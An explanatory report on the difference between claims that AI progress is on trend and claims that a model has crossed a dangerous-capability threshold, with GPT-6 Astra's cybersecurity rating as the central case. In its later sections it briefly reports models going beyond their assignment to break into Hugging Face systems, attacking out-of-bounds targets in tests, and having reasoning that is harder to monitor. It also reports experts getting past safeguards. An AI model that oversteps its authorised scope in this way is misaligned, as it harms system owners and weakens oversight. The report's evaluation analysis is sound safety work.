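# Telling steady AI progress apart from new dangerous capabilities in public claims

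## Two different claims about a new AI model

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the general-purpose AI model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The same day, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale for grading dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives the rating and the precautions that came with it.

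Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models on standard tests, reported something that sounded quite different. The results table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines many test results into one number. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reproduced the firm's first summary, "similar performance". Within a week, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Astra six points ahead of Sol on a revised version of the index.

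The two statements were consistent even before that revision. An overall index averages scores for office work, factual knowledge, coding and much else. A model can become far better at finding security flaws and barely raise its average, especially if it gets worse at something else, as Astra did on one set of workplace tasks. OpenAI was describing one dangerous ability, while Artificial Analysis was describing the model's general standing. Most public statements about a new model make one of these two kinds of claim, and many make both at once.

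### The trend claim

A trend claim compares a model's measured ability with what past progress would predict for its release date. "A leap", "more of the same" and "progress has stalled" are all trend claims.

Checking a claim of steady progress requires a measurement that covers several years of models. The basic tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks marked the same way for every model. A long record is hard to get because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Scores get so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates strong models. In OpenAI's launch table, for example, all six models listed scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

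A general index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score, so that new tests can replace old ones as they stop being useful. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does so by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch defines it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5, a 2025 model, at 150.

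Such a series makes the claim testable. Epoch AI fitted a straight line through the models that held the record on release and found that the record score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. For 3 September 2026, the day of Astra's launch, the line predicts 165.3, and Epoch expected the next record-holder to score between 162.0 and 170.8 with 90% probability. A model is ahead of trend if it scores clearly above that range and on trend if it scores within it, however large the gap to its predecessor. The first verdict on Astra, "level with the predecessor", therefore doesn't fully establish whether it is on trend. Sol was only eight weeks old, and the trend predicts a rise of about two points in that time.

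Whether a model is ahead of the trend depends on its release date as well as its score. A model that scores 165.3 would be exactly on Epoch's line if it were released in early September 2026. If the same model had been released a year earlier, it would have been 14 points above the line and far outside the expected range, which then ended at about 154.7. Its abilities, including anything it could do to a computer network, would be the same in both cases.

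The evidence for a trend claim is a series of earlier scores on the same scale, a line fitted through them, and a measure of how widely models scatter around that line. An alarming demonstration counts only as one result among many. A trend in "general" capability may also be narrower than the word suggests. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures showed progress speeding up, but those three lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can use those checks in training. The fourth measure, based on machine-learning tasks in which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A high index score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's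 own office, and none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Forecasts depend directly on trend claims. Anyone planning for next year's models extends a trend line like Epoch's, and needs to know whether the latest release changed its slope. Investors care too, because a company pulling ahead of the trend is worth more than one keeping pace with it. TNW's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* places OpenAI's talk of a new era in the context of a planned stock-market listing and an ongoing argument over how to value the leading AI companies while cheaper Chinese models gain ground. Commercial interest does not make a trend claim false, but it is a good reason to ask for the trend line and the scatter around it.

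### The threshold claim

A threshold claim states that a model has, may have, or lacks a specified ability that would make serious harm materially easier. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes dangerous skills from impressive ones by whether they weaken a real obstacle on a credible path to harm. Explaining uranium enrichment well is impressive, but it doesn't supply the centrifuges needed to do it.

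AI companies write down their thresholds in advance, in documents called safety frameworks. A framework lists the kinds of harm the company worries about, describes one or more levels of ability for each, and commits the company to stronger safeguards once a model reaches one of those levels. OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has the Responsible Scaling Policy. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. Whether the claim about Astra is true depends only on whether Astra can do that, not on whether anyone predicted it or whether the model sits above or below a line on a chart.

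The evidence comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help with or carry out a specified harm. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes several kinds. Some are sets of questions that a computer can mark. Others are longer written tasks or simulated environments, such as a practice computer network, in which the model acts by itself. In uplift studies, researchers measure how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they already had.

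These tests differ greatly in how close they come to measuring the harm itself. In one AISI study, people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol when they used a frontier model than when they used the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). CSIS cites this result alongside a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a multi-stage task at the bench. AI helped people write instructions, but the trial didn't show that it helped people do the lab work. A null result from 153 people doesn't exclude a modest effect, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger than those in the trial. But anyone who cited the protocol result as proof that a model had crossed a threshold would be claiming more than AISI measured.

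The results usually reach the public in a system card, a long document that a developer publishes alongside a model to report how it tested the model, what it found and which safeguards it applied. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through one from Anthropic in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. That card covers threshold evaluations for biology and autonomy, cybersecurity, safeguards, an outside group's assessment of the model's capabilities, and the model's welfare. The same document therefore contains material for both claims, sometimes a few pages apart.

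Decisions about how closely to guard a model and whom to let use it depend on threshold claims. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted the stored versions of the model, isolated its internal systems more strictly, monitored everything the model did there, and required an evaluation of its behaviour before internal use. The public version reviews and patches code but refuses more advanced security work, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack. OpenAI planned looser settings for defenders. These measures would still have been needed if the model had scored a few points higher or lower on a general index.

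### Four combinations

The two claims are true under different conditions, so one, both or neither can be true of a model. The table uses only one threshold, OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, because different companies' thresholds are not directly comparable.

| | Critical cyber level not reached | Critical cyber level reached |
|---|---|---|
| **On trend** | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025): ECI 155.1, predicted 155.0 | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), provisionally |
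| **Ahead of trend** | o1 (December 2024): ECI 142.7, predicted 134.3 from earlier kinds of model | No secure example |

The left-hand column relies on the inference that if Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level, then in the company's judgement none of its earlier models reached it. GPT-5.2 Pro set a record on Epoch's index but still landed almost exactly on the line, as an ordinary record does when the frontier keeps rising.

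OpenAI's o1 was among the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Epoch's line for the older, non-reasoning models climbs by about six points a year. o1 came out more than eight points above that line, which is over a year of progress at the old rate, and beyond the top of the expected range at about 139. Against the steeper line that Epoch later drew through the reasoning models, o1 looks unremarkable. Epoch drew both lines with hindsight, so a forecaster in December 2024 would have had somewhat different numbers. o1 departed from past progress without crossing the Critical threshold.

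Astra's place in the table is provisional because the "on trend" label relies on Artificial Analysis, which ranks models but doesn't fit a trend line. The firm first scored Astra below the current leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and then level with it after the revision, so it is hard to describe Astra as a leap ahead of the field.

The last cell is empty for lack of matching evidence. To fill it, a model would need both a score clearly above the predicted range and a verdict on this same threshold. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both from late 2026, are the obvious candidates because they lead Epoch's index. But a rising trend would put the newest leading models at the top anyway, so their rank alone doesn't show how far they are from the trend line. Anthropic also judges its models by its own framework, not by this threshold.

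The two claims are somewhat related. AISI found models improving in every domain it tested, including dangerous ones, so a model with a very high general score is more likely to have crossed some threshold than a weak one. The level of the score is a much better indicator of this than its distance from the trend, because a model exactly on the trend line in 2026 is far more capable than one that jumped above it in 2024, as Astra and o1 illustrate.

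### Capability and risk

Both claims are about capability rather than risk. Capability is what a model can do when testers try hard to get its best performance, which is why OpenAI ran its cyber evaluations of Astra without the safeguards that ordinary users encounter. Risk is how likely and how severe harm would be, given who has access to the model, what kind of access they have, and what defences are already in place.

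According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and everyone can use it. Organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical work have to apply. Because the model is the same, any claim about whether its underlying ability crosses a threshold must be true of both products or neither. But the risk from an anonymous user with Fable has to be assessed separately from the risk from a vetted laboratory with Mythos.

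Companies can also make different release decisions about models with similar abilities. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* judged it almost as capable of carrying out a cyberattack as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI offered a version to the public and relied on safeguards to block dangerous uses, while Anthropic held its model back. A reader who judged the models by these decisions alone would have thought their capabilities were far apart.

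How much a safeguard lowers the risk has to be tested separately. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain harmful requests, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as the other's. It still got past the safeguards of every system it tested. Access can also change without any new capability at the frontier. AISI cites outside estimates that openly downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months in 2025. If those estimates are right, restricting a closed model gives defenders time that they need to use to prepare.

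The effect of a new model also depends on who uses it. CSIS compares a harmful outcome to a gate, and an actor's money, skill, materials and access to a partly built ladder to which AI adds rungs. The same model may leave the gate far out of a novice's reach but let a state programme through if it lacked only those rungs. AI also helps defenders. Hugging Face, an AI company whose systems OpenAI's models broke into during a test in July 2026, used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

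That break-in involved no malicious user. The models went beyond their assignment on their own, which suggests that risk also depends on whether a model stays within its assignment. OpenAI later built a test for this behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, strayed past its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. However, OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, which increases the risk.

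## How steady improvement can produce a sudden danger

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, although the model's general scores were, provisionally, close to what past progress would predict. Both can be true without a hidden leap in ability because, by simple arithmetic, a smooth rise in ability can abruptly change what people can do with a model. The clearest example is a task with many steps.

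### Tasks with many steps

Suppose a task has 20 steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^20.

| Success per step | Odds per step | Steps right, on average | Whole task succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 16 of 20 | 1% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 18 of 20 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 19 of 20 | 36% |
| 98% | 49 to 1 | 19.6 of 20 | 67% |

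The odds of a correct step slightly more than double from each row to the next, so the rows are about evenly spaced in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). Log-odds are a sensible scale for steady progress because percentage gains have to shrink as a score nears 100%, and the formula behind the ECI uses them too. A tester who counts correct steps sees smaller gains with each row, while someone who needs the finished task sees a model go from almost never completing it to completing it two times in three.

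*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find the length of task a model can finish half the time. The answer is ln(0.5)/ln(p), which gives about 3 steps at 80% per-step accuracy, 14 at 95% and 69 at 99%. When accuracy is already high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. Scores on short tests can therefore level off while the length of task a model can finish keeps growing exponentially.

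The researchers also ran an experiment that required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model got a list of words, each paired with a number, and had to keep a running total as the researchers named words from the list. Qwen3-32B, an open model, was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of completing a run without errors fell below half within 15 turns. When models could reason before answering, GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps and the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. By the formula, that fivefold gap in length comes from a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step.

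The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed, regardless of what happened in earlier steps. Real models depart from this in both directions. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy dropped as the task went on, partly because the text grew longer and partly because models that saw their own earlier mistakes made more of them. Models that reason first didn't show this effect of seeing earlier mistakes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, asked two open reasoning models for twice as many steps and compared their accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version in all four experiments, and the longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. So step accuracy measured on short tasks probably overstates step accuracy on long ones.

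Clustered errors, by contrast, raise the share of tasks a model finishes at a given step accuracy. A model that got every step right in 95% of its runs and every step wrong in the rest would have an average step accuracy of 95%, but it would also finish the whole task 95% of the time, far above the 36% in the table. The effect of task length also depends on the kind of work. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open models on 396 tasks and gave credit for partly finished work. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

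Nobody has yet settled which curve describes AI agents' success on long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents (models that act through tools over many steps) have the same chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task. Doubling a task's length would then square the success rate. The idea fitted data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. In February 2026 Ord withdrew it in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because a new analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds. Zhao then showed that the data can't establish that either, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. The choice of curve matters for forecasts of danger because, as Ord notes,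 two curves that fit about equally well differ by a factor of 20 on the length of task an agent can finish 99% of the time.

The formula also assumes that a single mistake makes the whole task fail. If a model notices and repairs half its errors, its success rate on each step effectively rises from 90% to 95%, and its success rate on the 20-step task rises from 12% to 36%. So better error-checking can cause as abrupt a change as better work on the steps themselves. Repair takes time, though, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) observes that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty. Some mistakes also can't be repaired. In that paper's running example, an agent took 98 actions. Only two changed anything outside, and one of those was a message to the wrong person.

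### Cheap repetition

A model that succeeds in 1% of its tries has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries (1 − 0.99^100), even though it looks useless on most benchmarks. At a success rate of 0.1% per try, that chance is about 10%, and at 0.01% it is about 1%. All three models would score about zero on a test that allows one attempt at each of a few hundred tasks, so the improvement from one to the next would be mostly invisible.

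Repeated attempts also raise the chance of completing a long task. The weakest model in the table above finishes all 20 steps about 1% of the time, so someone who starts it 100 times has roughly a two-in-three chance of getting at least one finished run.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of repeated tries on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in software projects. One open model fixed 15.9% of them with a single try and 56% with 250 tries, while the best single-try system at the time fixed 43%. Automatic tests showed which fixes worked. On maths word problems, which had no such checker, going from 100 tries to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of the best standard method for choosing one answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

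Repeated attempts are therefore most worrying where a user can check success quickly and loses little by failing. Software often meets both conditions, because the user can run the code to see whether it works. Laboratory work mostly doesn't, since each attempt takes days and uses up materials, and a failure may not reveal what went wrong.

The tries also have to be independent, and often they aren't. On a set of programming-contest problems, Brown and colleagues raised a small model's score from 0.02% with one try to 7.1% with 10,000. If the model had had the same 0.02% chance of solving every problem on each try, 10,000 tries would have solved about 86% of them. Instead, it couldn't solve most of the problems even with 10,000 tries. Zhao cites a similar finding from METR's data, where 83% of the sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected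 if the runs were independent. So a reported success rate of 1% can mean that a model always succeeds at one task in a hundred and always fails at the rest, in which case more tries don't help.

Whether anyone would make all those tries depends on the price. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines the expected cost of one success as the cost of a try divided by the success rate. At $2 a try and a 1% success rate, a success costs $200 on average. If a human expert charges $500 for the same job, the model is cheaper once its success rate passes 0.4%. If someone also has to spend $10 checking each try, the cost per success at a 1% success rate rises to $1,200 and the break-even rate rises to 2.4%.

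Both parts of that fraction have been moving in the same direction. Erol and colleagues found that the expected cost of a correct answer to hard quantitative problems roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. Even when the cost falls smoothly, there is a particular day when it drops below the expert's fee, and from then on a buyer who cares only about price has reason to switch completely. The fee is irrelevant to someone who could never have recruited the expert. For them, the change comes when the cost drops below what they can spend.

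A weaker model given several tries can reach a danger threshold before a stronger model given one. Brown and colleagues found that a cheap open model fixed 29.6% of faults with five tries at each, for $10.80 in total, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% with one try at each, for $51 (2024 prices). A threshold test that gives the strongest model a single attempt could miss this.

### The choice of measure

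A third way steady progress can look like a jump is through a measure with a threshold. The blogger Scott Alexander made this point in April 2026, during a debate over whether Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill had appeared suddenly. If an AI starts at IQ 100 and gains one point a year, its score on a benchmark of tasks that require IQ 120 will stay at 0% for two decades and then go to 100% in year 20, even though the AI gained only one point that year, as it did every year.

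Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, quotes the example and accepts that a straight line becomes a jump if the only question is whether it has passed 10. But he replies that the tasks above the pass mark are sometimes the ones that matter, and then the practical effect is sudden even if the ability behind it grew gradually. He compares this to a driver who steadily adds fuel to make a car go faster, without knowing at what point the engine will explode. The explosion is sudden even though the fuel was added gradually.

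Alexander is right that a jump in a score doesn't prove a jump in ability, and Mowshowitz is right that this shouldn't reassure us if harm depends on reaching the pass mark. Which point matters more in a particular case depends on where the pass mark comes from. Sometimes the task itself sets it, since a program either runs or doesn't. In a written exam, the examiner chooses it, and a model that moves from 59% to 61% has hardly changed even if the pass mark is 60%.

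The example also depends on every task requiring an IQ of exactly 120. If the tasks were spread evenly between 110 and 130, the score would climb steadily from year 10 to year 30. Real benchmarks mix tasks of different difficulty, usually unevenly. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* compares their scores to a funhouse mirror that stretches some parts of progress and squashes others.

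### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers had debated the same question for years under the name "emergence". In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) noted that a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls very regularly as developers add computing power, data and size. Particular skills improved less predictably. Versions of GPT-3 with under 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. The researchers compared this to weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a given day, and warned that harmful abilities might arrive in the same way.

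Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected dozens of examples. By this definition, extending the smaller models' scores could not have predicted the ability. They acknowledged that marking only exact answers as correct can hide gradual improvement, and on six of their tasks the loss was already improving while the scores were still close to guessing. However, the loss didn't predict when the scores would jump, and some of the jumps came in classification tasks, which don't require several correct steps in a row.

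Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the objection in several ways in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Their model uses the same arithmetic as the 20-step table, with the digits of an answer in place of steps. When they scored GPT models' sums by the number of wrong digits instead of all or nothing, performance improved gradually, without the sudden jump. With more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance on the all-or-nothing score. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also produced "emergent" skills in simple image models by choosing a suitable score.

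This is strong evidence that many published jumps came from the scoring. It doesn't show that all of them did, and the paper states that language models may still have emergent abilities. A news item from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, was less careful and suggested that "we can perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

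Two papers from 2024 show why the matter stayed open. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss and found that performance on two large exam-style benchmarks rose sharply only once loss had fallen below a certain level. The turning point remained when they used continuous measures. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and colleagues found that, on one science test, the probability a model gave to the correct answer rose closely with computing power for about 90% of the questions. When they considered only the probabilities of the listed answers, that held for about 40%. A multiple-choice score also depends on how much probability goes to each wrong answer, which is harder to forecast. Switching to a smoother score did not restore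 the predictability.

That second result limits how useful the mirage paper is to anyone worried about dangerous abilities. A smooth measure gives early warning only if someone can use it to predict the all-or-nothing outcome that matters.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not restored confidence that particular abilities are predictable. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuous behaviour in small models even after accounting for the criticism of scoring. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) starts from the finding that models of the same size, trained from different random starting points, often either solve a task reliably or fail it entirely.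 Larger models succeed more often. The paper's own experiments, on models with 14 to 410 million parameters, trace the jumps to when a model learns, during training, which parts of the text to attend to for that task. If the same holds for far larger models, which nobody has shown, a developer could forecast the odds that a new model will have a given skill but would have to test the model to find out whether it does.

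Forecasting looks more promising when the ability is already present but rare. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the probability of a bad response to each test query to estimate how the risk grows with the number of queries. This helps because small tests can easily miss rare responses. A response that occurs once in a million queries has only a 1% chance of appearing among 10,000 test queries, but will occur about 100 times in 100 million. The method still relies on later queries resembling the tested ones, and a determined attacker's queries may not.

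### When "continuous" and "sudden" are both correct

"Continuous" and "sudden" don't contradict each other when they describe different quantities. If the model in the 20-step table moved down one row a year, its accuracy per step would rise steadily, while its chance of finishing the task would go from 1% to 36% in two years. It would be fair to call the first change continuous and the second sudden, provided that the harm required all 20 steps. If someone could do real damage with 15 of them, the danger would have existed from the first row.

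How sudden the change is depends on how fast people can respond. Two years gives a company that can update its software in a week plenty of time, but gives little to a hospital whose equipment lasts fifteen years. Release dates also matter, because the public sees progress only when models are released. If a developer skipped a release or kept its intermediate models private, outsiders would see the finished-task rate jump from 1% to 36%, even though the developer had seen it rise gradually.

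A sudden danger can still be foreseeable. A tester who had tracked success on each step would have known that the model was getting closer to finishing the whole task, while one who recorded only completed runs would have seen success rates near zero. Even the first tester would have struggled to predict when the model would finish the task, because it is uncertain how success on individual steps translates into success on the whole. Similarly, Mowshowitz writes that he had expected something like Mythos's hacking ability soon, but not that quickly or abruptly.

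## How far one skill can run ahead of general ability

A model can be close to the trend overall and newly dangerous in one field. But where Epoch AI has measured how far a general-purpose language model's skill in one domain is ahead of its general ability, the lead is equal to a few months of usual progress. Narrow models, which do one kind of work, could have much longer leads and may not show up on general benchmarks.

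### The case for a single general ability

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the benchmarks are meant to measure different things. If this correlation were strong enough, a model with an ordinary general score could not be exceptional at hacking or virology, and a general index would be enough to detect dangerous capabilities.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, measured how strongly scores on different tests were linked among earlier models. They collected scores for 77 open models from 21 families on tests of general knowledge, common sense, maths, programming, truthfulness and multilingual understanding. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation between models, then the sum that explains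 the most of what is left, and so on. The first component was roughly an average of all the tests and explained nearly 80% of the variation. The second gave more weight to maths and coding, and the third to programming. Together, the three explained about 97%.

The components also let the researchers accurately predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. That could hardly have worked if skill at agent tasks had developed independently of other abilities. But the prediction depended largely on programming ability, so the general average wasn't enough even here.

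Other researchers have disagreed about how many abilities there are. Ruan and colleagues cite one analysis in which a single factor explained 85% of performance and another that needed three factors to explain 82%. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes this conflict to test collections that don't cover enough kinds of ability. If a collection doesn't test a skill, analyzing its results can't show that the skill varies separately from others.

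Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* repeated the exercise with benchmarks created since 2023 and found a smaller general factor. The first component explains about half the variance, and every benchmark has a positive weight on it, so it still looks like general ability. The second component, which is only borderline significant, favours models that are good at operating computers and doing office tasks but weaker at vision and very hard maths. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, hence "Claudiness", and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

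The post offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs everything, so raising it improves the model at every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve all of them at once. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark tables, but only in the contingent world could a developer push hacking skill far ahead by spending its whole budget on it. Epoch takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths.

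### How much room the correlations leave

Even when benchmark scores are highly correlated, a model can be much better or worse in one field than its general ability suggests. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. As a rough guide, if two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.68, knowing the scores on one still leaves 73% of the original spread in scores on the other (√(1 − 0.68²) = 0.73). Some of that spread is noise in the tests, but much of it could reflect real strengths and weaknesses.

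The correlations also come partly from comparing models of very different ages. Height predicts vocabulary well among children aged 4 to 16, because older children are taller and know more words, but it predicts very little among ten-year-olds. Similarly, Epoch points out that models released years apart will rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark, while models released close together may rank differently on different tests. People judging a new release usually want to compare it with models from the same few months, where the correlations are least informative.

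Most importantly, these studies provide little direct evidence about dangerous skills. Ruan and colleagues included no test of hacking or virology, and none of the twelve benchmarks that carry most of the weight in Epoch's general component focuses on either skill. Hacking draws on programming, so it probably rises with the general factor to some extent, but only hacking tests can show how closely.

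### Astra's uneven profile

GPT-6 Astra is a current model that scores higher in maths than it does overall. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and 170 and 164 on the matching indices for maths and software engineering. The general score is within a point of the 165.3 that Epoch's trend line predicts for its release date, which supports the provisional "on trend" label. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November put Astra at 169, still within the expected range.

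At the usual 14 points a year, Astra's maths score is between three and four months ahead of its general score, and its software score is almost two months behind. This conversion is approximate, because maths and software scores may rise at a different rate from the general index. The software gap may also be noise. Epoch AI gives o1's general score a 90% interval almost three points wide, and a domain index is based on fewer benchmarks.

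Even so, such gaps are big enough to change the ranking. Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trails it by three in software engineering. Skills can also diverge within a single kind of work. Artificial Analysis found that on long office assignments, Astra produced better analysis but worse presentation than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Neither domain index explains why OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. Astra trailed the leader in software engineering, the closer of the two domains to hacking. But OpenAI also reported results on ExploitGym, which tests hacking directly by measuring whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time and Sol 30.3%. On ExploitBench, a similar test, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. Anyone who judged Astra's hacking ability by its software engineering score would have missed most of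 what was new.

An earlier jump was larger still. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of capture-the-flag exercises (hacking puzzles) in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialised for coding, scored 76% in November. On Epoch's trend, general ability would rise by only three or four points in three months. Some of the jump may come from the percentage scale, and OpenAI partly credited the models' ability to work alone for longer. The company said it would plan as though each new model could reach High, the level below Critical.

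### What specialised training bought

Training a model for one skill should show whether that skill can be developed separately. OpenAI provided a test case on 5 November 2026 with GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained specifically for authorised security research. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* calls the model "a major leap in security research".

On ExploitGym, the specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, succeeded 48.5% of the time and Astra 42.4%. The specialised training therefore added about six points, half as much as the earlier move from Sol to Astra, the new general model. Irregular, an outside AI security laboratory, found no overall gain from the specialised training. GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 of its 288 challenges and Astra solved 96, a difference small enough to be chance.

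Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI says the new model beats Astra on most cyber tasks. Irregular judged the two broadly comparable, though GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. That advantage could matter a lot in practice, since a real intrusion has many steps. Neither model got past fully hardened targets in OpenAI's challenges.

GPT-6 Cyber's early results on real software are impressive. It found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated high severity. But without a matching search by Astra, nobody can tell how many of those flaws Astra would also have found, and therefore how much the extra training added.

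The training also aimed to make the model attack only targets a researcher had authorised. In a test that placed deliberately easy targets out of bounds, GPT-6 Cyber attacked one of them in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Here too, much of the improvement may come from the general model, because Astra had already stayed within bounds in OpenAI's September test of the same behaviour.

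A specialised model may also differ from its parent in which requests it refuses. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes GPT-5.6-Cyber as a "more cyber-permissive" version of Sol, introduced when many defenders were complaining about refusals. A model that stops refusing looks more capable to a defender, but testing both models without safeguards might show almost no difference.

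OpenAI's ratings fit the same pattern, changing between generations but not between a general model and its specialised version. It rated both Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber High, and both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber Critical.

A 2025 experiment suggests a similar limit. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI trained the company's downloadable model gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. It still did worse than o3, a stronger general model that OpenAI rated below High in both fields, so focused training by a well-resourced team did not make up for the difference in general ability. Neither experiment rules out a larger effect from a much bigger investment, and both started from models that had presumably already been trained heavily on code.

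### Narrow biological models

The general factor describes models that can take the same tests. Some biological models can't, because they work with molecules, proteins or DNA instead of language. Such a model has no meaningful place on a general index, however good it is at its own task.

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* made the problem widely known in 2022. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues examined a small, specialised commercial model that had almost no general ability, even by the standards of that year. It normally proposed molecules with low predicted toxicity. When the researchers made it favour high toxicity instead, it listed 40,000 molecules above their chosen score in under six hours. The score was only a prediction, and the researchers made none of the molecules, so the study showed that such a model could produce candidates quickly, but not that anyone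 could make or use them.

In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading tools for their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*. They judged 13 to have high potential for misuse, and eight of those were fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international panel of experts, added that only 3% of 375 surveyed biological tools had any safeguards.

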